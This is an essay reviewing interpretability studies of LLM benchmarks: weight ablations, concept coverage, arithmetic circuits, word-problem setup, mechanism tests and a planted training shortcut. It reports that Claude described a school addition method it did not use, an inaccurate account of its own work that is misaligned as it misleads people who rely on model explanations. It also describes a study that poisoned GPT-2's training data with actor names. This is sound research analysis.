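The profiles also show a pattern that has more to do with format than with ability. The "inductive" weights rank among the top three on all six multiple-choice benchmarks, but ninth on GSM8K and last on NQ-Open, where the model writes its own answer. It is hard to see why continuing a sequence of letters would matter more for pronouns than for arithmetic. Many of these weights may help the model choose among options, which all 2,000 inductive questions require.

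A few scores are negative because Llama did slightly better on LogiQA without its long-term knowledge, semantic or quantitative weights, and on WinoGrande without its temporal or semantic ones. Kim and colleagues argue that outside knowledge leads the model towards plausible wrong answers on these tests, but the gains are too small to need an explanation. They put the gain on LogiQA at one to two percentage points, but their own scores imply less. The most negative score is −0.0098, and a perfect model would be only 75 points above chance because LogiQA has four options, so the gain can be at most 0.0098 × 75, or about 0.7 points. On WinoGrande, the same calculation gives less than 0.1 points.

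### Do the three models agree?

If the profiles describe the benchmarks and not just Llama, other models should have similar ones. For each benchmark, Kim and colleagues rescaled a model's ten scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. They then compared models using Jensen–Shannon similarity, where 1 means identical profiles. The similarities ranged from 0.53 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.64. The researchers call the profiles broadly consistent, noting that all the similarities are above 0.5.

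But unrelated profiles wouldn't score 0.5. CommonsenseQA and NQ-Open are the paper's main example of two benchmarks that need very different abilities. Applying the printed formula to their Llama profiles (with base-2 logarithms, and each profile scaled to add up to 1) gives a similarity of 0.75, which is higher than the 0.64 typical for the same benchmark on two different models. Some software reports the square root of the divergence instead. If the researchers used that, the pair would score between 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.64 would indicate some agreement, but not much.

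### What a 4% loss means

Kim and colleagues give raw accuracies for only two of the ten abilities on two of the benchmarks. Readers can recalculate only those scores, and the recalculated scores don't match the published ones.

| Weights switched off | Benchmark | Before | After | AIS from these accuracies | Published AIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | GSM8K | 77.3% | 74.2% | 0.040 | 0.060 |
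| Quantitative reasoning | NQ-Open | 17.9% | 13.6% | 0.241 | 0.070 |
| Contextual recall | GSM8K | 77.3% | 73.5% | 0.049 | 0.072 |
| Contextual recall | NQ-Open | 17.9% | 12.0% | 0.328 | 0.088 |

The published figures are too high for GSM8K and too low for NQ-Open, so a single scaling mistake can't explain the difference. If the raw accuracies are right, NQ-Open is about as sensitive as HumanEval, and coding stands out less clearly.

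On the recalculated figures, switching off the weights tied to "quantitative reasoning" lowers Llama's score on a maths test by 4% and its score on NQ-Open, a trivia test, by 24%. The gap is partly due to Llama's low starting score on NQ-Open, which makes any loss a larger share of that score. The trivia score still falls more in percentage points, by 4.3 compared with 3.1 for maths.

This result is unlikely to mean that GSM8K is mislabelled and needs little quantitative reasoning. GSM8K answers have to be calculated, so a model that had lost the ability to do arithmetic would fail nearly all the problems unless it had memorised the answers. The question about Alice's apples, which helped to define the "quantitative" weights, resembles an easy GSM8K problem. If Llama needed those weights for such problems, removing them should have lowered its GSM8K score far more than its trivia score.

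The ablation more likely missed most of the ability. Arithmetic may depend on many more weights than the 1% removed, or other weights may have compensated for the loss. The 1% probably also includes weights that help with everything, such as those for reading English. An AIS depends on how much a benchmark needs an ability and how much of that ability the ablation removed. Kim and colleagues interpret a score near zero as little or no reliance on the ability, but that follows only if the ablation removed the ability.

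Their sample answer suggests that it often isn't. In the GSM8K question, Charisma works eight hours a day and walks for five minutes every hour, and the model has to work out how many minutes she has walked after five days. The original Llama correctly answers 200. A damaged copy (the paper doesn't specify which ability was missing) converts the working day to 480 minutes, multiplies by 5 to get 2,400 and by 5 again to get 12,000. Every multiplication is right, but the copy treated "five minutes every hour" as five minutes every minute.

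The ranking of abilities is also less certain than it looks. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the difference in score between switching off contextual recall and switching off quantitative reasoning comes to nine questions. The paper gives no margins of error.

Testing each damaged copy on all ten sets of 2,000 questions would help separate the two explanations. If the ablations are specific, the copy without "quantitative" weights should do much worse on the quantitative questions and about as well as before on the other nine sets. The paper doesn't report these results. It reports that the ten sets of weights form distinct clusters, but not how much they overlap.

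### Comparing with random weights

The main text and appendices also report no control that zeroes the same number of randomly chosen MLP weights, so readers can't tell how much of each loss comes from general damage to the model.

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, did include this control. They studied five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and looked for weights that matter for maths and not for other things. They used a simpler importance score, the size of each weight multiplied by the size of the activations it acts on. The main difference is that they also ranked the weights by importance for a non-maths task, either reading comprehension (RACE) or general knowledge (MMLU), and excluded every maths weight that also ranked near the top for that task. Then they set the remaining maths weights to zero.

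When the researchers didn't cross any weights out, the ablation destroyed the models' maths ability, but also their performance on RACE and MMLU. When they did, the models still lost their ability to solve GSM8K problems, but their scores on the other two tests fell about as much as when the researchers removed random weights. This suggests that many of the most important weights for a task are also important for other tasks. Kim and colleagues also rank weights by importance, but they don't cross any out.

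This is decent evidence that a GSM8K score depends on something that reading and general knowledge don't require. However, Christ and colleagues tried removing eight different shares of the weights, from 0.01% to 15%, and report whichever worked best, which makes the method look better than it is. GSM8K also requires a model to write out several steps, while RACE and MMLU only require it to choose an option, so some of the removed weights may be needed for long answers rather than maths.

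Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. Christ and colleagues could remove the model's ability to solve the problems, possibly by zeroing many more weights, whereas the "quantitative" ablation lowered its score by 4%. Since the model and benchmark are the same, the size of that drop must depend largely on which weights the researchers removed and how many, so it doesn't measure how much maths GSM8K requires.

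### How the finding grew in the citing

Kim and colleagues mainly conclude that most benchmarks combine several abilities, and that labels such as "maths" or "logic" leave out much of what the benchmarks measure. This is plausible even without the ablations, since GSM8K problems require both reading and arithmetic.

A few months later, *Beyond Accuracy* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) cited the study as having shown "mechanistically" that benchmarks "often fail to test their advertised skills" and reward "alternative mechanisms" instead. It is a position paper in favour of judging models by their internal procedures, with a small experiment on database queries, and the claim about benchmarks is part of its motivation.

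This goes beyond the evidence in two ways. First, the AIS of the expected ability is positive in every row of the first table above, so switching off its weights always lowered the model's score. The results are therefore compatible with all six benchmarks testing the skills they are named for, along with others. Second, Kim and colleagues didn't identify any alternative mechanism. Needing to read as well as calculate to solve a word problem doesn't count as one. They measured how far scores fell when they removed certain weights, but didn't trace how the model got from a question to an answer.

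The exaggeration has some basis in the original. Kim and colleagues warn in their introduction that models may be exploiting patterns in the data, and they write that LogiQA, "marketed as a logical reasoning benchmark", relies most on temporal and commonsense reasoning. They base this on scores of 0.033 for each of those two abilities and 0.019 for deduction. With no random control or margins of error, a gap of that size is weak evidence.

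### Which concepts does a benchmark activate?

A different approach leaves the model intact and records what is active inside it while it processes a benchmark. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders for this in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*. They call the autoencoder's features "concepts", which a language model labeled. The autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B has about 65,000 features.

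For each question and each concept, the researchers average the concept's activation over all the tokens in the question. From these averages they calculate two numbers:

coverage = the concept's total activation over the benchmark / the average total for all concepts

performance = the model's average score, with each question weighted by how strongly it activates the concept

If a concept has an activation of 3 on a question the model gets right and 1 on a question it gets wrong, the concept's performance is 3/(3+1), or 0.75. Coverage is meant to reveal gaps in the benchmark, and performance is meant to reveal gaps in the model.

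Ten benchmarks for maths, reasoning, factual accuracy and bias covered concepts very unevenly. One of the most active concepts was "English Premier League football discussions, especially about Manchester teams". The researchers found 314 concepts that none of the benchmarks covered, including one for an assistant explaining why it needs more information. Nine of the ten benchmarks each missed at least 30% of all concepts. That isn't necessarily a fault, because most concepts are irrelevant to any given benchmark. A language model judged between 4.9% and 34.5% of Llama's concepts relevant, depending on the benchmark. But some of the missing concepts do seem relevant, such as "The need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence", which was missing from AGI Eval, a set of reasoning questions.

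People can check findings like these by reading the benchmark. The activations of another model, Qwen3 4B, suggested that MMLU lacked questions combining Cuba with military conflict, or the Middle East with historical events. The researchers searched the benchmark and confirmed that it had no questions about the Cuban Missile Crisis or the Arab Spring. The method seems useful for finding topics a benchmark has left out.

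Concept activation reveals little about how a model earns its score, and Bohacek and colleagues are clear that it doesn't imply competence. A word problem about football will activate football concepts, but the model would presumably give the same answer if the problem were about tennis instead. Ablation has its own problems, but it does show that the answers depend on whatever the researchers removed.

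The performance numbers have a similar problem. Llama's weakest concepts included politely rejecting inappropriate requests, cooking times, palindromes and the addition sign. It also did badly on adjusting the contrast of images, although it can't process images. The researchers found that text about photo editing was activating that concept. A low number means the model did badly on questions where the concept was active, and the researchers acknowledge that those questions may simply have been harder.

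Bohacek and colleagues tested one weak concept, "Foreign languages, names", further. Qwen3 4B answered a logic question about two people ten times with the people unnamed and ten times with them named Omar and Mahmoud. It was right eight times without the names and three times with them. Bohacek and colleagues call this direct evidence of a weakness with foreign names. But they used only one question, and a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 7% of the time. They also compared foreign names with no names, so English names might have caused the same drop. And the experiment changed the question, not the concept's activation, so it can't show that the concept was responsible.

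In another check, the researchers kept Llama's benchmark scores but replaced its activations with those of a different model, Gemma 2 2B. The strong and weak concepts covered themes similar to those found with Llama's own activations. The researchers take this as a sign that the method is robust and works even for models that have no autoencoder of their own. But Gemma's activations contain no information about how Llama reached its answers, so if they lead to much the same conclusions, the method is mostly describing the questions.

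## Tracing how a model reaches its answer

To learn how a model's weights produce its maths score, researchers follow a question through the model and work out what each step contributes. Arithmetic suits this well because the questions are short and nobody disputes the answers.

The models in these studies don't add and subtract the way schools teach. Someone reading a benchmark score needs to know whether the models' method fails on some inputs, which would make it a shortcut, or is another way to calculate correctly.

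### How Llama subtracts 68 from 226

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues asked whether language models calculate with a general procedure or recall answers from their training data. They mainly studied Llama 3 8B, and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3 70B and two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts were bare arithmetic problems like "226 − 68 =", with both numbers between 0 and 300. Llama 3 represents each number of this size as a single token, so it must produce the whole answer in one step.

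To find the circuit, the researchers patched one attention head or MLP layer at a time with values from another sum, such as "21 + 17 =". They then measured how far the probabilities shifted from 158 towards 38. Most MLP layers had a sizeable effect, but very few attention heads did.

They then replaced everything outside the circuit with average values and calculated its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything averaged) / (whole model − everything averaged)

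Each term in the faithfulness score is the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any token. The circuit's faithfulness ranged from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues describe the circuit as explaining about 96% of the model's performance, but this figure measures faithfulness, not accuracy. The ratio is 1 when the right answer has the highest logit and slightly below 1 when another token's logit is slightly higher, so a circuit could have a faithfulness of 0.96 and still get many arithmetic problems wrong.

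In outline, this is how the circuit handles 226 − 68:

1. The first MLP layer adds information about each number. One of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another to numbers ending in 8, such as 68.
2. Three attention heads copy the 226, the minus sign and the 68 to the position of the equals sign.
3. From layer 16 of 32 onwards, MLP neurons respond to patterns in the combined information. A neuron in layer 24 is highly active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range.
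4. The contributions add up in the residual stream, and 158 ends up with the highest logit.

Nikankin and colleagues call a neuron like the one in layer 24 a heuristic. Some heuristics respond to a range, and others to a remainder or a pattern of digits. One subtraction neuron is active when the result is divisible by 8, and the numbers it promotes most include 192, 384 and 288. An addition neuron responds to results with a 6 in the tens place. Other neurons respond when the two numbers are identical, and in subtraction they promote the answer 0.

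Several neurons together can specify an answer that no single neuron is precise enough to give. Suppose one neuron makes results from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for results with a 5 in the tens place, and a third for results ending in 8. Many numbers meet one or two of these conditions, but only 158 meets all three.

In the second half of the model, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness, a total of 3,200 for each of the four operations. An automated procedure matched 91% of these neurons to at least one heuristic. It counted a match when the arithmetic problems that most strongly activated a neuron overlapped by more than 60% with those the heuristic predicted. The researchers had drawn up the list of heuristics by looking at activation patterns, and they acknowledge that the categories are human ones.

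### Switching the heuristics off

To test whether the heuristics matter, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type, such as those that respond to an even first number. They then compared accuracy on 100 sums that fit the heuristic and 100 that didn't. On the sums that fit, accuracy started at 95% and fell by an average of 29 points. It generally fell less on the others. We would expect a partial loss if each answer depends on several heuristics at once.

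In a second experiment, the researchers chose which neurons to switch off for each problem. For 226 − 68, they switched off neurons whose heuristics matched 226, 68 or the answer, 158. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose heuristics didn't match. *Benchmark Profiling* lacked a control like this, which is one reason the evidence here is stronger. The effect also appeared in the other three models and was strongest in the two Llama models.

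The knockouts don't explain how a neuron comes to be active only when the result is between 150 and 180. The result depends on both numbers, so the neuron or the layers before it must have done a rough subtraction. Some earlier neurons respond to only one of the numbers and seem to prepare information for later ones, but a list of heuristics doesn't show how the model combines them. The word "heuristic" may therefore make the procedure sound cruder than it is.

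The researchers also examined Pythia at different points in its training to see whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method, and found no sign that they had. The heuristics built up gradually, and at every stage the researchers tested, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. But even fully trained, Pythia scores only 30% on addition and 4% on subtraction, so its training may be a poor guide to how a competent model learns. Its 75% on division is higher only because rounding down to whole numbers makes half the answers 0.

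### Which sums go wrong?

A complete arithmetic algorithm, carried out without errors, would get every problem right. Llama 3 8B answered 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of divisions correctly. The 70B model did much better on multiplication (99%) but worse on division (73%).

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that the smaller model got right with 50 it got wrong. The wrong ones matched more heuristics on average, although the researchers had suspected that they matched too few. For these sums, the neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker. This suggests that the heuristics are imprecise, not that they leave out a certain kind of sum. The researchers didn't identify a harmless change to the question that reliably breaks the procedure, so the study alone gives little reason to call the procedure a shortcut.

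*Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (2025) reports failures of this kind. Models did much worse when symbols replaced the usual digits, their accuracy changed erratically as the numbers got longer, and they sometimes gave different answers to a + b and b + a. The symbol result is the least convincing, because the model also has to learn an unfamiliar notation. Swapping the two numbers is a fairer test, because order doesn't matter in addition. Llama's heuristics suggest a possible cause, since many of its neurons respond specifically to the first number or to the second, and the two groups don't necessarily mirror each other. Testing this guess would require tracing a sum that a model gets right in one order and wrong in the other.

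Other researchers have found procedures that look more like an algorithm. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes addition as a sequence of stages, and cites earlier reports of attention heads that pass on carries and layers that add up columns of digits. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small model on six-digit addition and worked out its algorithm. They copied its weights into a larger model and trained that model mostly on subtraction. The larger model reused the addition circuits for both operations.

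So transformers can learn more orderly methods, at least when addition is all they learn. The way a model reads numbers may also affect the method it uses. Column addition works on separate digits, but Llama reads 226 as one unit. Nikankin and colleagues say that models reading one digit at a time might work differently.

### Two paths to 95

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, does addition. They built a replacement model in which 30 million features replace the neurons of the MLP layers. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how the features influence one another and the answer. The replacement is imperfect, so the graph is a hypothesis about the real model. They tested it by suppressing or activating features in Claude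 itself.

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. In the approximate path, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. In the other path, which handles only the last digits, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

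This is an unusual but valid way to add. If the estimate is within four of the true sum, the last digit always determines the answer. If the estimate is off by six, the answer would be off by ten but still have the right last digit. One could therefore test for this weakness by checking whether a model's wrong answers tend to be off by exactly ten.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for this longer prompt contained the same features as before, so anyone grading Claude on its explanation would have credited it with a method it didn't use. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and to do addition through a separate process. Balepur and colleagues treated models' explanations as tentative evidence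 for the same reason.

The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where an observation had started at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was probably 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. Volume numbers count up from the journal's founding, so the model could get 1995 by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

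A component that calculates correctly in a citation isn't relying on the format of a maths test. This is good evidence against a shortcut, but it comes from a few selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they present are the successful ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku and the Llama 3 models also date from 2024 and are much weaker than the models developers benchmark now.

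### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used the same method on a two-step question. Claude correctly completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have done this by identifying the state as Texas and then finding the capital of Texas, or by using a learned association between Dallas and Austin. The graph shows both a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a path that skips Texas.

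In this experiment, the researchers could change the middle step itself, whereas the partial-query test can only exclude questions that a model can answer from a fragment. They left Dallas in the prompt but replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude answered "Sacramento". A direct association between Dallas and Austin can't produce that answer, so Claude must be able to use the state to find the capital.

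The swap doesn't show how much each path contributes without intervention. The researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features, and replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state sometimes took stronger activation. If either path alone is enough to produce "Austin", Claude would still get this question right with the Texas step missing. On a benchmark of two-step questions, a correct answer could come from the named skill and another path at once.

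### Splitting a word problem in two

In all these cases, a right answer may overstate the model's skill, but a wrong answer can also understate it. To solve a GSM8K problem, a model has to work out what to calculate and then calculate it, and exact-match scoring gives no credit for getting only the first part right.

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested the two parts separately in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* They were mainly interested in what models can do without chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. They tested three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion. They used problems from GSM8K, which take two to eight steps, and from SVAMP, which take one step but may include irrelevant information.

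Each problem came in four versions. In one example, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes.

| Version | What the model sees | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The word problem | 10 |
| Calculation only | 12 × (50/60) | 10 |
| Setting up, with numbers | The word problem | 12 × (50/60) |
| Setting up, with letters | The problem with $x an hour and y minutes | x × (y/60) |

Without written reasoning, the models were better at setting up GSM8K problems than at calculating the answers. The paper shows most of these scores only as bars, but it gives exact figures for how much written reasoning raised them, which sets an upper limit on the scores without it. Llama 3 8B gained 64.8 points on the original problems, and since it can't have ended above 100%, it must have started at 35.2% or lower. The table gives limits for the other scores, calculated the same way.

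| Model | Setting up, with letters | Calculation only | Original problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 45.7% | at most 35.2% | at most 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.5% | at most 39.5% | at most 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 76.8% | at most 41.8% | at most 40.3% |

For all three models, the score on the original problems understates how often the model can work out what to calculate. The largest Qwen model set up more than three quarters of the problems correctly but solved at most two fifths.

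Written reasoning mostly helped with calculation. Across the four largest models, it raised scores by an average of 62.8 points on the original problems and 58.7 on calculation alone, but by only 17.6 on setting up problems with numbers and 6.7 on setting them up with letters. Developers usually let models write out their steps on GSM8K, so the understatement applies mainly to tests that demand an immediate answer.

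The comparison also favours setting up problems over calculating the answers. A model that answers with an expression can work out each part as it writes, token by token, while a model that answers "10" has to finish the whole calculation before it writes anything. Some of the gap may come from this chance to work in steps rather than from greater skill at setting up problems. The models may also have been trained on GSM8K's published solutions, which include the calculations, and so have partly memorized how to set the problems up.

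On SVAMP, by contrast, even the smallest Llama models were good at calculating, and they often did better at that than at setting up the problem. According to the abstract, calculation was the bottleneck on both benchmarks, but the results in the appendix support this only for GSM8K. The difference makes sense, because a chain of several operations is harder to do in one step than a single operation such as 76 − 25.

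Calais, Franco and colleagues (2025) made a similar split in *Disentangling Text and Math in Word Problems*. They turned word problems from GSM8K and Brazil's college entrance exam into purely mathematical ones. They too concluded that understanding the text and solving the equations are separate dimensions of performance.

### Moving a minus sign between problems

The split test doesn't show that a model sets up the problem when it answers directly. Cheng and colleagues looked for this step inside the model, using 3,600 new problems with one or two operations and numbers up to 50. Most of the analysis covers Llama 3 8B and problems with one operation. The problems came in pairs that differed only in the operation. For example, a person with five apples gets three more in one problem and gives three away in the other.

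Cheng and colleagues started by applying the logit lens to the last token of the prompt. Words and symbols for the right operation, such as "+" or "add", began to stand out around layers 13 and 14. The two numbers appeared in layers 15 and 16, and the answer began to appear at layer 18, mainly through the MLP layers. They call this sequence "abstract-then-compute".

To test it, they copied the activations of one layer from a problem whose answer is 5 + 3 = 8 into a problem whose answer is 11 − 7 = 4. If the sequence is right, the result should depend on the layer:

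- At layers 13 and 14, only the plus should carry over, so the model should move towards 11 + 7 = 18.
- At layers 15 and 16, the numbers 5 and 3 should start to come with it, so 18 should lose ground to 8.
- At layer 18, the answer should be 8.

The probabilities followed this pattern. One problem was stated only in letters and had the answer x − y. Copying its activations into a problem with the answer 5 + 3 made the model favour 2 over 8. The first problem contained no numbers, so the copied activations must have carried over only the operation. Copying activations worked about as well when the two problems had unrelated stories, and it also worked for multiplication and division. Two Qwen models went through the same stages, but in later layers.

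This is strong evidence that the models choose the operation before they calculate, but it doesn't show how they choose it. "Gets more" and "gives away" are strong cues, so a model that had learned to link certain phrases to plus or minus could produce the same results without understanding the situation. The problems may also contain errors. One pair printed in the paper has its labels reversed, with saving photos to a drive counted as addition and gaining cloud storage as subtraction.

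The stages fit well with the arithmetic circuit. Nikankin and colleagues found that the heads that copy the two numbers to the end of a bare sum are in layers 15 and 16 of Llama 3 8B. The numbers in a word problem arrive in the same layers. Once the model has chosen the operation, it may pass the sum to the same neurons it uses for a bare sum. Whether it does is still an open question, because Cheng and colleagues leave the role of individual components to later work.

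It is also unclear whether the sequence holds for real GSM8K problems, most of which need more steps than those in the patching experiments. When Cheng and colleagues added a second operation, Llama 3 8B got only 16.5% right, and they continued with only the Qwen models.

On harder problems, setting up the problem correctly can become the main difficulty. *From Abstract to Contextual* (2026) rewrote competition problems from AIME and MATH-500 as realistic scenarios and tested 61 models on them. Scores fell by an average of 13 points, even though the rewriting wasn't meant to make the reasoning more complex. In a second version, which turned stated conditions into sub-problems, scores fell by 20 points for proprietary models and 34 for open ones. Most errors came from setting up the problem incorrectly, and these errors were more common when the original problem was harder. A low score on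 word problems can therefore reflect either weak calculation or a misunderstood problem, depending on how hard the problems are and whether the model may write out its steps.

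## Models built to take a known route

Cheng and colleagues could test their account of how Llama chooses an operation, but nobody knows the model's true route, so it is hard to say how often accounts like theirs are wrong. Some researchers therefore train small models themselves and control what the models can learn from. They can then check whether an internal test gives the correct result.

### Two models that write database queries

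Habibi and colleagues ran this kind of experiment to support their case for judging models by their internal procedures. They trained two copies of a small language model to turn English requests into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. One copy always saw the schema, which lists the database's tables and columns, and the other never did.

The requests use synonyms instead of the actual table and column names. For "Pull up url from safekeeping copy", the schema lists a table called "backup" with a column called "website", and the correct query is SELECT website FROM backup. A model can find both names by reading the schema, but one that has never seen a schema has to learn from other examples that "url" usually means "website". The original model had trained only on short stories, so it can't have learned SQL elsewhere.

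In the table, exact match is the share of queries that are entirely correct, and field accuracy is the share of table and column names that are correct.

| Schema in training | Schema in the test | Exact match | Field accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72.1% | 93.5% |
| No | Yes | 10.4% | 83.6% |
| Yes | No | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 94.0% | 99.1% |

When each model is tested the way it was trained, one reaches 93.5% field accuracy and the other 99.1%. Habibi and colleagues argue that a score like this doesn't show whether a model looks names up or guesses them. They propose an internal test based on activation patching instead.

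The test uses 100 pairs of prompts. The clean prompt has the right column name in its schema, and the corrupted one has a different word in the same place. For each prompt, the researchers subtract the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one. Then they copy the clean activation at the schema word into the corrupted run, one layer at a time, and calculate:

gap = clean difference − corrupted difference

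recovered fraction = (patched difference − corrupted difference) / gap

The fraction is capped at 1. An example passes if it meets three rules:

1. Sensitivity: the gap is at least 0.4 in either direction.
2. Recovery: patching at least one layer gives a recovered fraction of 0.9 or more.
3. Reuse: the layer that most often reaches 0.9 across all the examples also reaches it on this one.

Suppose the difference is 2.5 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, so the gap is 2.0. If patching layer 1 raises the corrupted difference to 2.4, the recovered fraction is (2.4 − 0.5) / 2.0, or 0.95. The example meets the first two rules, and meets the third if layer 1 is the most common high-recovery layer.

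The model trained with the schema passed 76% of the examples. The other model passed 59%, although it had never seen a schema in training and should have failed. If you thought a model was equally likely to be either of the two, seeing it pass one example would raise the probability that it was the schema-trained one from 50% to only 56%.

Habibi and colleagues present the 17-point difference on the internal test as an improvement on "standard accuracy", where they put the gap at 5 points. That 5-point gap is in field accuracy. The models differ by 21.9 points in exact match, so an ordinary score separates them better than the internal test does. Removing the schema from the input is even more revealing. The schema-trained model then drops from 94% to zero, though part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar prompt format.

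The text and the results table also give different effect sizes for some types of replacement word. The effect size here is the difference between the two models' average gaps.

| Pair of words | Passes, trained with schema | Passes, trained without | Effect in the table | Effect in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related column names ("price", "cost") | 55% | 25% | 0.53 | 0.53 to 0.57 |
| Unrelated column names ("price", "brand") | 75% | 70% | 0.51 | not given |
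| Related other words ("mouse", "rat") | 80% | 45% | 0.57 | 0.53 to 0.57 |
| Unrelated other words ("mouse", "car") | 95% | 85% | 2.28 | 1.61 |
| Column name and other word ("price", "rat") | 75% | 70% | 0.77 | 2.35 |
| All | 76% | 59% | 0.93 | 1.23 |

The five effects in the table do average 0.93, so the figures in the text probably come from a different calculation. Each type has only 20 examples, so a five-point difference in the pass rate is a single example.

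The rules may explain why the wrong model passes so often. The two prompts differ in one word, so copying in the clean activation at that word before the first layer runs is the same as putting the right word back. Recovery would then be complete in any model, whatever it does with the word. The formulas number the layers from 0 but don't specify whether the copied value comes from before or after each layer. Even after the first layer, though, much of the information about the word is probably still at that position. The second and third rules may therefore add little to the first, which requires only that the model's preference changes. A model could meet the first rule just by favouring words that appear in its prompt.

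Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds need calibrating on tasks where the mechanism is known. With other thresholds, the schema-trained model stayed 10 to 20 points ahead. They still recommend that future benchmarks require a certificate of the model's mechanism alongside its accuracy. Their test isn't ready for that use because it passes the wrong model on most examples.

### Two ways to look up a value

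An internal test can also miss a route because the model keeps information somewhere the researchers didn't check. This happened to Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) when they compared transformers with several newer designs in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*. Most of these designs were state space models, which carry a summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every earlier token.

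They trained small models from scratch on associative recall. Given "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the model should answer 3, the value that came after C. All pairings are equally likely, so memorising common pairs doesn't help. The researchers didn't plant a route, but earlier theoretical work had described two ways to solve the task:

- In induction, the model first links each key to its value, for example by recording at the 3 that it came after a C. When C comes up again, the model looks for that record.
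- In direct retrieval, the model forms no such links in advance, and searches for the value when it reaches the final C.

To distinguish them, the researchers corrupted the earlier C, which made the right answer much less likely. They then restored the original activation at one position just before the second layer, and measured how much of the probability came back:

attribution = (restored probability − corrupted probability) / (original probability − corrupted probability)

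If the probability of the right answer drops from 0.9 to 0.1 and restoring the activation at the 3 brings it back to 0.9, the attribution is 1. The first layer must then have stored the key at the 3.

With 32 pairs to remember, transformers reached 100% accuracy, a design called Based reached 99%, and Mamba, a state space model, reached 91%. H3 and Hyena failed. Transformers and Based stored the key at the value. In Mamba, H3 and Hyena, restoring the value did little but restoring the final C often worked, so the researchers classed all three as using direct retrieval.

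A later version of the paper revises the conclusion about Mamba. Mamba does link keys to values, but it stores the link at the next key, which is the F in the example. A short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, moves the information there. The original measure did not cover that position.

Arora and colleagues also designed a harder task, Associative Treecall, in which a key and its value can be several tokens apart. An everyday equivalent is "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", where the answer is John. Transformers, Based and Mamba all did well. Transformers and Based again stored the link at the value, while recovering Mamba's performance generally required restoring the key or the final query. Without its short convolution, Mamba still scored 93.4%, close to Based's 92.2%, but now it stored the link at the value too. So one design can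 take different routes depending on its parts and the task, with little change in its score.

None of these routes is obviously a shortcut, since they all find the value in the text. The difference may still matter for longer lists, because earlier theoretical work found that direct retrieval has less capacity than induction in state space models. Treecall, however, has another route, because its grammar makes some pairs more common than others. Models got a fair number of answers right even with the key corrupted.

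### Actor names in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They planted a cue by inserting actors' names into about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews. One actor, labelled "Good", appeared only in positive reviews, and another, labelled "Bad", only in negative ones.

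They then tested the model on roughly 10,000 new reviews, each in three versions. The table shows its accuracy.

| True sentiment | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

Accuracy fell by 33 points on average when a review contained a name that pointed to the wrong answer. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, accuracy fell by 72 points, and the model got nearly all of the reviews with misleading names wrong. A few dozen examples can be enough to create a serious shortcut that ordinary test reviews wouldn't reveal.

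To find where the model processed the names, the researchers compared reviews containing the Bad actor's name with the same reviews containing a random name of the same length. They used path patching, a version of activation patching that controls which later components receive the copied values. One attention head in layer 11 had by far the largest direct effect on the label, and two heads in layer 10 had smaller effects. The main head attended more to the Bad actor's name than to a random name. The MLP layers had little direct effect, but the heads depended on what these layers had added at the name, especially the first MLP layer.

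The researchers know the name caused the drop in accuracy, so they can measure how much of the effect their circuit accounts for. They gave the model reviews with random names and copied in only the circuit's values from the Bad actor runs. This reproduced 57% of the drop on positive reviews and 69% of the gain on negative ones. The circuit therefore missed a substantial part of the effect, even though the researchers had planted the cue themselves.

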